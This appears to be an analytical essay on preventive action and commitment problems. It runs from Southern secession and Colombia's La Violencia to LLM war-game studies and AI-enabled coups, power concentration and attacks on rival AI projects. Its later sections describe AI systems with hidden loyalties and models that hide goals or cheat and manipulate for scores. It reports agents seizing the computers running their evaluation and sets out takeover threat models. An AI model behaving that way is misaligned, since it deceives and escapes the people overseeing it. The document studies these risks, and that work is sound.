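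Some large and well-understood shifts in power have happened peacefully. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Leaders may hold back for reasons of their own, so cases like this matter as much to the theory as wars do, though historians have less reason to write about them.

### The secession of the American South

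Seven slave states left the United States between December 1860 and February 1861, before Abraham Lincoln took office. The political scientist Barry Weingast explains the timing with a commitment problem. In *Political Stability and Civil War* (1998), he argues that slaveholders had relied on an informal rule to protect slavery from the national government, under which free and slave states entered the Union in roughly equal numbers.

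The rule mattered because each state has two senators whatever its population. The free states grew faster and won a widening majority in the House of Representatives, but half the Senate gave the South a veto. In 1846 the House passed a ban on slavery in any land the country might take from Mexico, but it died in the Senate. Because of the veto, the South could believe that the North would tolerate slavery without having to trust Northern intentions.

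California's admission as a free state in 1850 broke the balance between free and slave states, leaving 16 free and 15 slave. By 1860 there were 18 free states and still 15 slave states, and little land remained that seemed suited to plantation slavery and could form new slave states. Southern politicians tried to open Kansas to slavery instead, which provoked the rise of the Republican Party, whose central aim was to stop slavery from spreading. Lincoln then won the presidency with about 40 percent of the vote and without carrying a single slave state.

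Documents from the time show a preventive motive for secession unusually clearly. In its declaration of the causes of secession, South Carolina warned of what would happen when the Republicans took over the government: "The guaranties of the Constitution will then no longer exist." The historian James McPherson, in *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988), calls secession a "pre-emptive counterrevolution", or a preventive one in the terms used here. The timing also favored the secessionists, because until March 1861 the president was James Buchanan, who held that secession was illegal but that he had no power to stop it by force.

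The danger secessionists feared was still some distance away. If the South had stayed, the Republicans would have been a minority in the Senate. A constitutional amendment abolishing slavery needed the consent of three quarters of the states, so the 15 slave states could have blocked it until the Union had 60 members. If the four northernmost slave states had given up slavery, the other eleven could have blocked it until there were 44 states, which happened in 1890. Secessionists worried more about what would happen in the meantime. Lincoln would appoint postmasters and customs officers throughout the South, and Republicans might use these posts to build a following among white Southerners who owned no slaves. The shift would be slow, but owners of land and enslaved people had reason to look decades ahead.

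Shortly before Lincoln's inauguration, Congress tried to make a promise binding by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to interfere with slavery in the states. Lincoln said he had no objection, but none of the seven seceded states came back. A commitment problem is only part of the reason. The Republicans refused to let slavery expand into the western territories, and Lincoln privately urged his allies not to compromise on that. On this question the rising side was unwilling, rather than unable, to promise restraint, because its voters had elected it to stand firm.

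Historians have other objections. Michael Holt, in *The Political Crisis of the 1850s* (1978), puts more weight on the collapse of competition between two national parties. This competition had largely disappeared in the states that seceded first, and voters there had lost confidence that ordinary politics could protect them. William Freehling's *The Road to Disunion* describes a divided South in which a determined minority, led from South Carolina, forced the rest to act. The loss of the sectional balance also can't explain why only some slave states seceded, because all 15 had lost the same veto. Enslaved people made up nearly half the population in the first seven states to secede, and about 29 percent in the four that seceded only after the fighting began and Lincoln called for troops. The other four slave states never seceded. How much a state had at stake in slavery seems to have determined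 whether it acted on a fear that many shared.

Many Southern secessionists expected the North to let them go, or to give up after a battle or two. Because they expected very little destruction, even a distant loss of power could seem worth acting on. The war killed at least 620,000 soldiers and ended slavery within five years. If they had expected such a destructive war, more of them would have stayed in the Union, so the case is better evidence that fear of decline causes early action than that it causes people to knowingly accept great losses.

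### Colombia's La Violencia

In 1946 the Conservative Mariano Ospina Pérez won Colombia's presidency with about two fifths of the vote because the Liberals, who had governed since 1930 and had more voters, split between two candidates. The Liberals kept their majority in Congress and could expect to win back the presidency once they reunited. The Conservatives used their time in office to take over local posts and the police, and fighting between supporters of the two parties spread through the countryside. The fighting grew much worse after a gunman murdered the Liberal leader, Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, in April 1948. In November 1949, as Liberals in Congress prepared to impeach him, Ospina closed Congress and ruled by decree. That month another Conservative won a presidential election that the Liberals boycotted. Estimates of the deaths in the conflict, known as La Violencia, run to about 200,000.

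The closing of Congress, a self-coup by a minority about to lose office, is the part of the story that most resembles preventive action. In *When Is Democracy an Equilibrium?* (2011), Mario Chacón, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik study the fighting in the towns instead. They argue that a party with enough supporters to win elections also has enough to win fights, in reply to the common view among political scientists that democracy lasts when every party has a fair chance of winning next time.

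In a simplified version of their argument, the party that loses a town's election keeps a fifth of the benefits of local power, a fight destroys a fifth of those benefits, and a party's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the population. A minority of 20 percent can expect 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from fighting, so it accepts its 0.2. In an evenly divided town, the loser can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so it rebels. The winners would do better to give it 0.4 and keep the peace, but once they control the police, nothing obliges them to keep giving it that share.

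"When Is Democracy an Equilibrium?" examines Colombian municipalities between 1946 and 1950 and finds that violence was more intense where the two parties' support was more evenly balanced. This seems to conflict with de Figueiredo's work on American legislatures, in which evenly matched parties can tolerate each other's laws. The results probably differ because having many voters gives a party in an American state a turn in office, while in rural Colombia it also gave a party many armed men.

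The town-level pattern doesn't isolate a preventive motive. In the simple version above, nobody's power is about to change, and the loser fights because of what it can win now. In balanced towns, driving out a few hundred voters could also decide the next election, which would produce the same pattern for a different reason. To show prevention, a study would need to find more violence where one party expected to lose power, regardless of the current balance.

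Historians also doubt that the parties explain most of the killing. Paul Oquist, in *Violence, Conflict, and Politics in Colombia* (1980), attributes it to a partial collapse of the state, which let local disputes over land and other matters turn violent under party names. Mary Roldán's *Blood and Fire* (2002), a study of the department of Antioquia, finds the worst violence on the periphery, where the regional government had little authority, rather than in the central towns where the parties had long competed. Both accounts are consistent with a commitment problem, since a weak state can't enforce bargains, but in both, fear of losing office is one cause among several. The party leaderships ended their own conflict with a pact to alternate the presidency and divide government posts equally from 1958.

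### Language models as declining powers

Researchers have recently replaced the human players with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which each side chooses every round to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The instructions ranked attacking a passive opponent as the best outcome and being attacked while passive as the worst. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, nearly always in the first round. When the models could exchange non-binding messages, the figure fell to 42.5 percent, an effect similar to that of chat among the students in Nanjing. When they knew that the game had exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Neither side's power changes during the game, so it tests pre-emption and the effect of a known end, not prevention.

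*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) simulates a situation closer to that of a declining power. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides wrote an assessment, forecast the other's move, and then simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Two of the seven scenarios described one state as a rising challenger and the other as a declining hegemon.

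Payne reports that in every game based on these two scenarios, the models reasoned about fleeting opportunities and about acting before the balance of power shifted. In one, the declining state was the aggressor, and the model playing it wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further". He considers this strong support for the theory that rising and declining powers fight over such transitions.

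The scenarios had supplied much of this reasoning. They told the rising state that this was its moment, and the declining state that looking weak would speed its decline. Claude, playing a rising power, wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Those words are not in the power-transition prompts that Payne prints, so they may come from another part of the instructions, or Claude may have invented them. Another scenario, about fear of a first strike, told both sides that the "window for preemptive action is closing rapidly" and that failure to act first meant certain destruction. A model that strikes after reading this is following its briefing rather than working out the logic of early action itself.

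The rules also did not include the decline in power described in the scenario. Each state's forces were the same regardless of which state was described as rising, and only combat weakened them. The side that escalated further gained territory, and neither side could make a binding offer. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so there was no bargain that could have failed.

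In 12 of the games, however, a real deadline stopped play at a fixed turn, and the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. This looks like a player acting before a loss becomes final, but the deadline games also had more desperate storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

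An earlier experiment by the same researcher, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), gave language models a choice between negotiating, matching an opponent and escalating. The models took more risks when the scenario described their position as a loss, but they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. Although the two studies used different models and options, the contrast suggests that a description of decline is not enough by itself to produce extreme moves.

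Payne responds to the charge that he primed the models by noting that each one played both sides and that they behaved very differently under identical instructions. This is a fair reply to the claim that the wording dictated how far they escalated. But it doesn't explain why the models talked about a closing window in every power-transition game, as one would expect if they took the idea from the text or from the many books on strategy in their training data. Testing whether they were responding to the shift in power itself would take a comparison like the one Quek made with people, in which the story stays the same and only the shift in power, or the ability to make a binding promise, changes.

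## How control of advanced AI could shift power within a country

Every coup, purge and rebellion described so far depended on large numbers of people. Plotters needed soldiers who would follow them, and new rulers needed officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this need for cooperation spreads power through a society and that advanced AI could remove that need. A small group, or even one person, could then seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

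Control of AI could shift power within a country if the AI surpassed the best human experts in fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and could also run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 Forethought described these abilities as far beyond those of existing systems, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. Whoever controlled such AI might hold a decisive advantage, a lead in capability large enough to impose their will on all rivals and keep doing so. A faction that believes this has reason to care more about who controls AI than about who wins the next election.

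### Loyal forces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A head of state or a general could staff the armed forces and government offices with AI systems that obey only him. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order, leak it or carry it out slowly, and Forethought regards such resistance as one of the main checks on power throughout history. A leader could ask for obedient systems openly. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson notes that a head of state who commands the armed forces could argue that military robots should follow his orders, as drones do now. He thinks this would violate the clear intention of the United States Constitution but is not confident that its text forbids it.

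An AI system could also secretly serve one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to build in such a loyalty, especially if AI has replaced their engineers and no one else sees the work. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect.

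Finally, very few people might have access to the strongest systems. The cost of developing leading models is rising so fast that fewer organizations can afford it, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Automating research could also push most researchers out of a project and leave only its senior people with full access. A leader with better AI than anyone else would find it easier to obtain loyal forces or to hide an AI system's loyalty from inspectors.

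### How large a shift would be dangerous

Automated forces that obey one leader shift power in the sense used here. Suppose an army command would have a 0.5 chance of beating the president in a fight today, but only a 0.2 chance once the president has automated forces. Both sides are very patient, and whoever wins a fight governs alone for good. The shift is 0.3, and whether the army attacks before then depends on how much a fight would destroy.

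If a fight destroys 0.3 of the prize, the shift in power must exceed 0.43 for early action to be worthwhile. The army can expect 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of each year's budget if it strikes now. The president will later be able to secure 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so he can credibly promise the army up to 0.44, and it holds back. If a fight destroys only 0.1, the shift need only exceed 0.11. The army can then expect 0.45 from striking, while the president will be able to secure 0.72 and can credibly promise it at most 0.28. The army therefore strikes, although the shift is 0.3 in both cases.

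A seizure of power using advanced AI may destroy little. Coups are often bloodless already, and much of the damage comes afterwards, when people refuse to work with the new rulers. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about a military government in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. If AI could do the work of strikers and of officials who resign, their refusal would harm a new ruler much less.

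But AI could also make a fight far more destructive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid technological change, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that faster research could bring. Two factions with advanced AI might also wreck each other's data centers and power supplies, and by then the whole economy would depend on them. The more destructive a fight would be, the larger the expected shift in power must be to prompt early action, and if a fight would destroy half of what the factions are fighting over, no shift is large enough.

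A faction that seizes power also risks losing control of its own AI. Suppose a seizure destroys a tenth of the prize and adds a one-in-five chance that the AI follows nobody's wishes and everyone loses everything. The expected loss is then 0.28, and the shift in power needed to make a seizure worthwhile rises from 0.11 to 0.39. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that even a 5 percent chance should deter company leaders, since they already live comfortably. For a faction that weighs expected gains, a 5 percent chance raises the shift needed only to 0.17. Davidson answered that a company that has already decided to deploy a system has accepted most of this risk, so a coup may add little to it. He conceded that plotters might have to spread their system faster than they otherwise would. If a rival would run the same risk anyway, the faction faces it whether or not it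 acts, so the risk does not deter a seizure.

### What losers could still defend

These figures assume that the loser of a fight gets nothing. Losers today usually keep something, because the winner needs their labor, taxes or military service. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, argue that automation could undermine each of these. Forethought compares the danger to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil revenue to become less accountable. A government that could live on taxes from AI companies might likewise have less reason to make its citizens prosper.

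If the loser keeps a share s of whatever the fight leaves, very patient sides fight when the shift exceeds d/[(1 − d)(1 − 2s)], where d is the share of the prize that the fight destroys. The table gives the shift needed for a few values:

| Share the loser keeps | Fight destroys 0.1 | Fight destroys 0.3 | Fight destroys 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | No shift is enough | No shift is enough |
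| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.71 | No shift is enough |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 | No shift is enough |

AI would move a country down the table if it made the losers dispensable, and to the left if it made seizing power easy. Forethought's argument implies both effects. In the bottom left corner, even a modest shift in power is dangerous. In the right-hand column, the losers' share makes no difference.

### Speed, growth and the first move

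*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, forty years of technical change would occur during a four-year term of government, while elections, trials and legislative hearings took as long as they do now. The paper notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed.

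Speed matters in the formula because the rising side can guarantee compensation to its rival only until it becomes stronger. In the oil example, the smallest dangerous shift was about 0.31 when the change took a year. If the change takes a month, the party has only a month's budget to hand over, so a shift of just over 0.25 is enough to be dangerous.

Fast economic growth weakens this compensation further. In the same example, the army narrowly preferred peace when the party's chance was about to rise by 0.3. Suppose AI is also about to make every later budget ten times larger. The coup is now worth about 51 to the army and the party's best offer 47.8, so the army launches the coup. The party can guarantee payment only from this year's budget, which is now tiny compared with what is at stake. But a faction that could live in luxury on a small share of the new wealth has less reason to gamble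 for the rest, provided it trusts that it will receive its share.

Moving first could also bring a large gain. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to persuade them that the coup has already succeeded. A minority can win this way even if most of the army privately opposes it. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an automated army might be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, the bargain fails once moving first adds about 0.06 to a side's chance of winning. If it would destroy three tenths, the threshold is about 0.21.

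Stead and Hobbs point out that a gap in AI capability could open gradually, rapidly or all at once, for example if someone hacks a system or takes control of it by force. A gap that opens all at once leaves no time for preventive action. Hidden loyalties in AI systems would have a similar effect, since a faction can't act early against a shift it doesn't see. But it can act on suspicion alone, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arms programs.

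### A win that nobody can reverse

Rivals often tolerate each other because the one out of power may govern later. In de Figueiredo's model, two parties that each govern half the time can leave each other's laws alone, which is worth 0.7 a year to each. A party that breaks this truce gains 0.3 in the first year but loses 0.2 in every later year, once its rival retaliates. If a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit this year, the later losses add up to 1.8, more than the 0.3 gain, so the truce lasts.

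Suppose the party in office can make its rule permanent but would lose a tenth of the prize each year by doing so. Success is worth 0.9 a year forever, or 9 in total, while tolerance is worth 7. The loser gets no later turn, so it cannot retaliate. If a failed attempt would leave the party with nothing, trying is better than tolerance once the chance of success is above about 78 percent. Greater patience does not change this threshold, because it raises the value of permanent rule and of tolerance in the same proportion.

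Tolerance is worth even less to a party that expects its rival to seize permanent rule. Suppose the means of permanent rule will be ready next year, and whichever party is then in office is certain to use them. Waiting gives today's governing party 0.7 this year and an even chance of 9 from next year, which comes to 4.75 after discounting. A hasty attempt this year is the better choice if its chance of success is above 53 percent. Both parties would still prefer lasting tolerance if they could rely on it.

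Seizing power is also worth more if the win is permanent, as a lasting end to democracy would have been for the rich in the recession example. Forethought thinks that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future. Stead and Hobbs write that earlier regimes changed or ended because leaders died, their own senior officials turned on them, stronger rivals challenged them, or the society's values changed. They think AI could weaken all of these causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), in its discussion of concentrated power, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, on "infinitely stable dictatorships".

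Nobody has observed such a regime, and a large lead in AI is not enough to establish the claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power amounts to permanent disempowerment only if the available means of correction also fail, which needs its own explanation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the winner would be secure. If control of a superintelligent system is enough to subvert any existing authority, the next person to gain control of it could overthrow the winner in a "snap coup", for instance through a backdoor inserted by an engineer.

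Even a moderate risk of this kind makes early action much less attractive. If the new ruler has a 10 percent chance of losing power each year, the value of the army's coup in the oil example falls from 5.6 budgets to 2.9. But a faction that mistakenly believes its win will be permanent still has the motive to act early.

### Rulers who no longer need partners

In the earlier illustration of the coup–civil war trap, a ruler who purged his allies cut his yearly risk of losing office from 10 to 6 percent. If automated forces left a 1 percent yearly risk of a coup after a purge, and only one rebellion in fifty succeeded instead of one in five, his total yearly risk after a purge would be 1.2 percent. Surveillance and automated offices might also let him govern distant regions without local partners, so he would lose little by removing them.

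Roessler and Ohls argue that power sharing lasts because rival groups are able to retake the capital. An army of machines that obeyed one ruler would also end that ability.

However, his partners can see this coming, and they are strongest before the automation is complete. This puts them in the same position as the army before the oil revenue begins, and the ruler knows it, so he has reason to purge them first. According to the theory, the danger is therefore greatest when machines have begun to replace soldiers but human officers still command enough troops to stage a coup. Until machines begin to replace soldiers, the ruler needs his partners, and once the automation is complete they can do little to him.

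A leader might also struggle to recruit accomplices. Forethought warns that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. A general who foresees this has no reason to believe promises of reward, since he could not enforce them afterwards. The commitment problem then protects the existing government, unless the leader's AI is already good enough for him to act alone.

A ruler with automated forces would still depend on their suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Sharma and Monalisa's newspaper column *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* argues that public authority increasingly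 operates through privately built systems. A ruler who suspected his supplier of a hidden loyalty would struggle to confirm it, like the African leaders who could not tell which officers were plotting. He could exclude an AI company more safely than a general, because he can send police to its offices, but he might lose the use of its systems.

### The factions and their interests

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies most likely to attempt a coup using advanced AI. Political parties and the security services also have a stake in who controls AI, because whoever holds office helps decide which systems the government buys and who inspects them. These groups' chances of seizing power differ greatly.

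A head of government starts with lawful authority over the army and the civil service, and can pursue control of AI in public. Company leaders have the strongest systems by default, but Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that they would face higher technical hurdles. A loyalty secretly built into a model has to stay hidden for years, and anyone with a stored copy of the model could expose it with a better test. Armies would also use hundreds of specialized systems and have their own reviewers, so one company might never control them all.

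*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The figure mixes gut estimates with a simple model and has wide ranges. In this estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that company leaders take on their own add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

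One of the two largest routes in that analysis is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Powell's calculation has two sides with opposed interests, so it does not cover such an alliance. The alliance would have its own commitment problem, because each partner might later be able to do without the other. Companies and governments also have disputes, and Stead and Hobbs describe the one between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power.

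Divisions within factions may also matter more than divisions between them. If a general wins control with machines, his soldiers lose their importance along with his rivals, so they have reason to resist him. The same is true of a party leader's organizers or a company's engineers. Rival leaders also have some common interest. Forethought argues that as long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power, even the most powerful have good reason to support protections against anyone doing so. That reason weakens as it becomes clear who is ahead, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power among the measures that are feasible only before then.

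In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited scientists' fears that AI would escape human control. Their stated fears were of AI itself or of companies moving too fast. These fears give little sign that parties already expect a domestic rival to use AI to rule permanently, as the argument about factions requires.

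### How well the premises stand at the end of 2026

The evidence is strongest on capability. Paul Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) predicted in a series of lectures in November 2026 that AI would improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. Christiano led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He cites an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, and he thinks that as early as 2027 a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government and might succeed. He is describing AI that acts for itself, but if such AI could defeat a government, it could presumably do so for a person who controlled it.

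The same lectures give reason to doubt that a leader could rely on AI to be loyal. Christiano argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A leader who tried to build an obedient army with these methods would risk losing control of it, as discussed above. This risk would deter a cautious leader, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway.

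Released models in November 2026 did not fit the premise that one project will have a large lead. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and trailed it by three points on another index. But companies don't release everything they have, and Forethought expects a lead to widen quickly once AI can do AI research. The fastest routes to a coup depend on robots that fully replace soldiers, which are still only predicted.

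Forecasts of when such AI will arrive vary widely. Mowshowitz wrote that AI capable of overthrowing governments might exist within a year, and added, "We also might not." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in February 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was mid-2030. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. Many of those researchers would probably give earlier dates now, given the progress since then, but a gap of almost seventy years between the answers to two similar questions shows how uncertain they were.

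In the theory, this uncertainty can determine whether a faction gains from acting early. Suppose advanced AI would raise a rival's chance of winning a fight by 50 percentage points if it arrived in the next few years, and that the chance would otherwise stay the same. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, a patient faction gains from acting early once it puts the chance of arrival above about 22 percent. If a fight would destroy three tenths, the threshold is about 86 percent. Leaders who share Christiano's expectations would put the chance above 22 percent, while leaders who relied on the 2023 survey's 10 percent for 2027 would put it below.

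*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a related argument about states. The United States would find it hard to promise restraint credibly if rivals were very confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. The paper argues that rivals will more realistically remain uncertain, in which case modest reassurance may be enough to keep their fear below the level at which they would start a preventive war.

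## Why actors who expect to lose power may still wait

Most writing on AI and preventive action concerns states, particularly whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI projects before those projects could change the balance of power. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that writers disagree sharply about how likely this is. Their reasons also matter for factions, but several change when both rivals live under one government.

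### The dispute over attacking a rival's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. They expect threatened states to sabotage the leading project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and they think the threat of sabotage already discourages an open bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

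Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states understand this. A nuclear-armed rival would then expect to lose its ability to retaliate. It might attack with hackers or conventional weapons and gamble that the war would stay limited. (Katzke and Futerman call this a preemptive attack, but it is preventive in the sense used here.)

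Katzke and Futerman see only three circumstances in which the rival would hold off from preventive action. The rival might not grasp what AI could do, but then the front-runner would have little reason to race against it. The front-runner might hide its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Katzke and Futerman do not argue for their two assumptions, so their conclusion holds only if leaders believe those assumptions.

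In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. The two leading countries also both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

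Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack, however. Leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip industry.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what leaders will believe. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, asked whether the race would make war more likely and answered, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

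Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding. Powell's formula may explain why. Suppose a state without advanced AI expects its chance of winning a fight to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, while a state with a monopoly expects its chance to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 as others catch up. The shift is 0.4 in both cases. But a fight between equals might destroy 0.3 of the prize, in which case patient actors would tolerate any shift below 0.43, so the state without advanced AI waits. A fight that one side dominates might destroy only 0.1, which lowers the limit to 0.11, so the monopolist attacks.

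Inside a country, the monopolist would be a government or company that already had the strongest AI and acted to stop others from getting it, for instance by banning competitors or seizing their computers. If the RAND finding applies within countries too, those in the lead deserve closer watching than those who fear falling behind.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive, and who would hold it

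James Fearon, whose 1995 article posed the original puzzle about war, has doubts about whether superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025) argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to locate an enemy's submarines or shoot down all its missiles, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Sceptics also point out that a brilliant invention still has to be procured and produced. Others think that spies would soon erase any lead.

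The doubts about submarines and missiles offer little reassurance to a domestic faction, because a president can crush the opposition without defeating a nuclear arsenal. AI that left the balance between states unchanged could still determine who governs. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect superintelligence to make a successful coup far more likely. Procurement takes time at home too, since factories have to build the machines and units have to adopt them. This gives a threatened army command time to wait and see, though the command can also see when its time is running out.

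A faction may also wait because it expects automated forces to bring an advantage but doesn't know who will get them. When the army command was sure the president would get them, and a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, it struck because striking was worth 0.45 to it and waiting at most 0.28. If the army and the president are instead equally likely to get them, the president could later claim either 0.72 or 0.18, an average of 0.45. That leaves the army up to 0.55 on average, more than the 0.45 it would get by striking, so it waits.

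Rivals inside a country often doubt who will end up in control, because it could be a head of government, a company, a security agency or an army. Between states there is less doubt, since there are only two leading contenders, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says it is unclear whether the winner could keep its own politics stable. Doubt can also lead to war, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, so each side may believe it has a good chance of winning.

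### What an early strike could achieve

Attacking a rival's AI program means hitting many targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, argues that without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. It adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), Hendrycks replies to such critics that capable states would still threaten to sabotage projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. This is a stronger reason to expect threats and some interference than to expect that interference would stop the program.

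An attack that only delays a rival's rise is worth much less than one that prevents it. Suppose a state now receives half of some yearly benefit and would receive a fifth once its rival pulled ahead. If the state gives up the equivalent of one year's whole benefit by attacking, it gains only if the attack postpones the loss by more than three years and four months, even if it values later years as much as this one. When the delay ends, the state faces the same choice again.

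A government can reach targets inside its own country much more easily than targets abroad. It can arrest executives, revoke licenses or cut off electricity, and it doesn't need to guess where the data centers are. A faction that seizes the state, such as the army command, can also take over AI systems that a foreign attacker could only destroy. It would take its rival's advantage for itself instead of only removing it, which makes early action more tempting at home than abroad.

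Actors who expect to lose power may be unable to prevent it. An opposition party, for example, does not control the police. A government can close an AI company, but engineers may keep copies of its model, and competitors and other countries remain free to continue. Closing the company therefore does little for a faction that fears the technology itself, though a faction that fears a particular rival can still gain from removing him.

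### Fear of escalation and the force of law

An attack on a nuclear power could end in nuclear war. How much this risk deters leaders depends on how bad they think the alternative is. Suppose a state would lose 0.4 of everything it values if its rival gained a decisive advantage, and all of it in a nuclear war. If an attack that avoided nuclear war were sure to succeed and caused no other losses, the state would gain on average from attacking whenever the chance of nuclear war was below 40 percent. If such an attack would succeed only half the time, the threshold falls to 25 percent. A state that regarded domination as a loss of 0.9 would accept a much higher risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

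Katzke and Futerman think the option of a limited attack could make war more likely, since such an attack looks less likely to provoke full retaliation. As evidence that actors who are behind may fight, they cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to military conflict. Players lose nothing when they choose war, so the game shows that this reasoning comes naturally to people, but it is weaker evidence of how leaders with cities to lose would act.

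Factions rarely face nuclear retaliation, but the law can deter them from moving first by punishing their members personally. Suppose an opposition faction expects to get 0.3 of the prize if it stays within the rules. A coup has an even chance of success and would destroy a tenth of the prize, so it is worth 0.45 if failure leaves the plotters with nothing. If they count prison or execution as a further loss of 0.4, the coup is worth only 0.25, so they wait.

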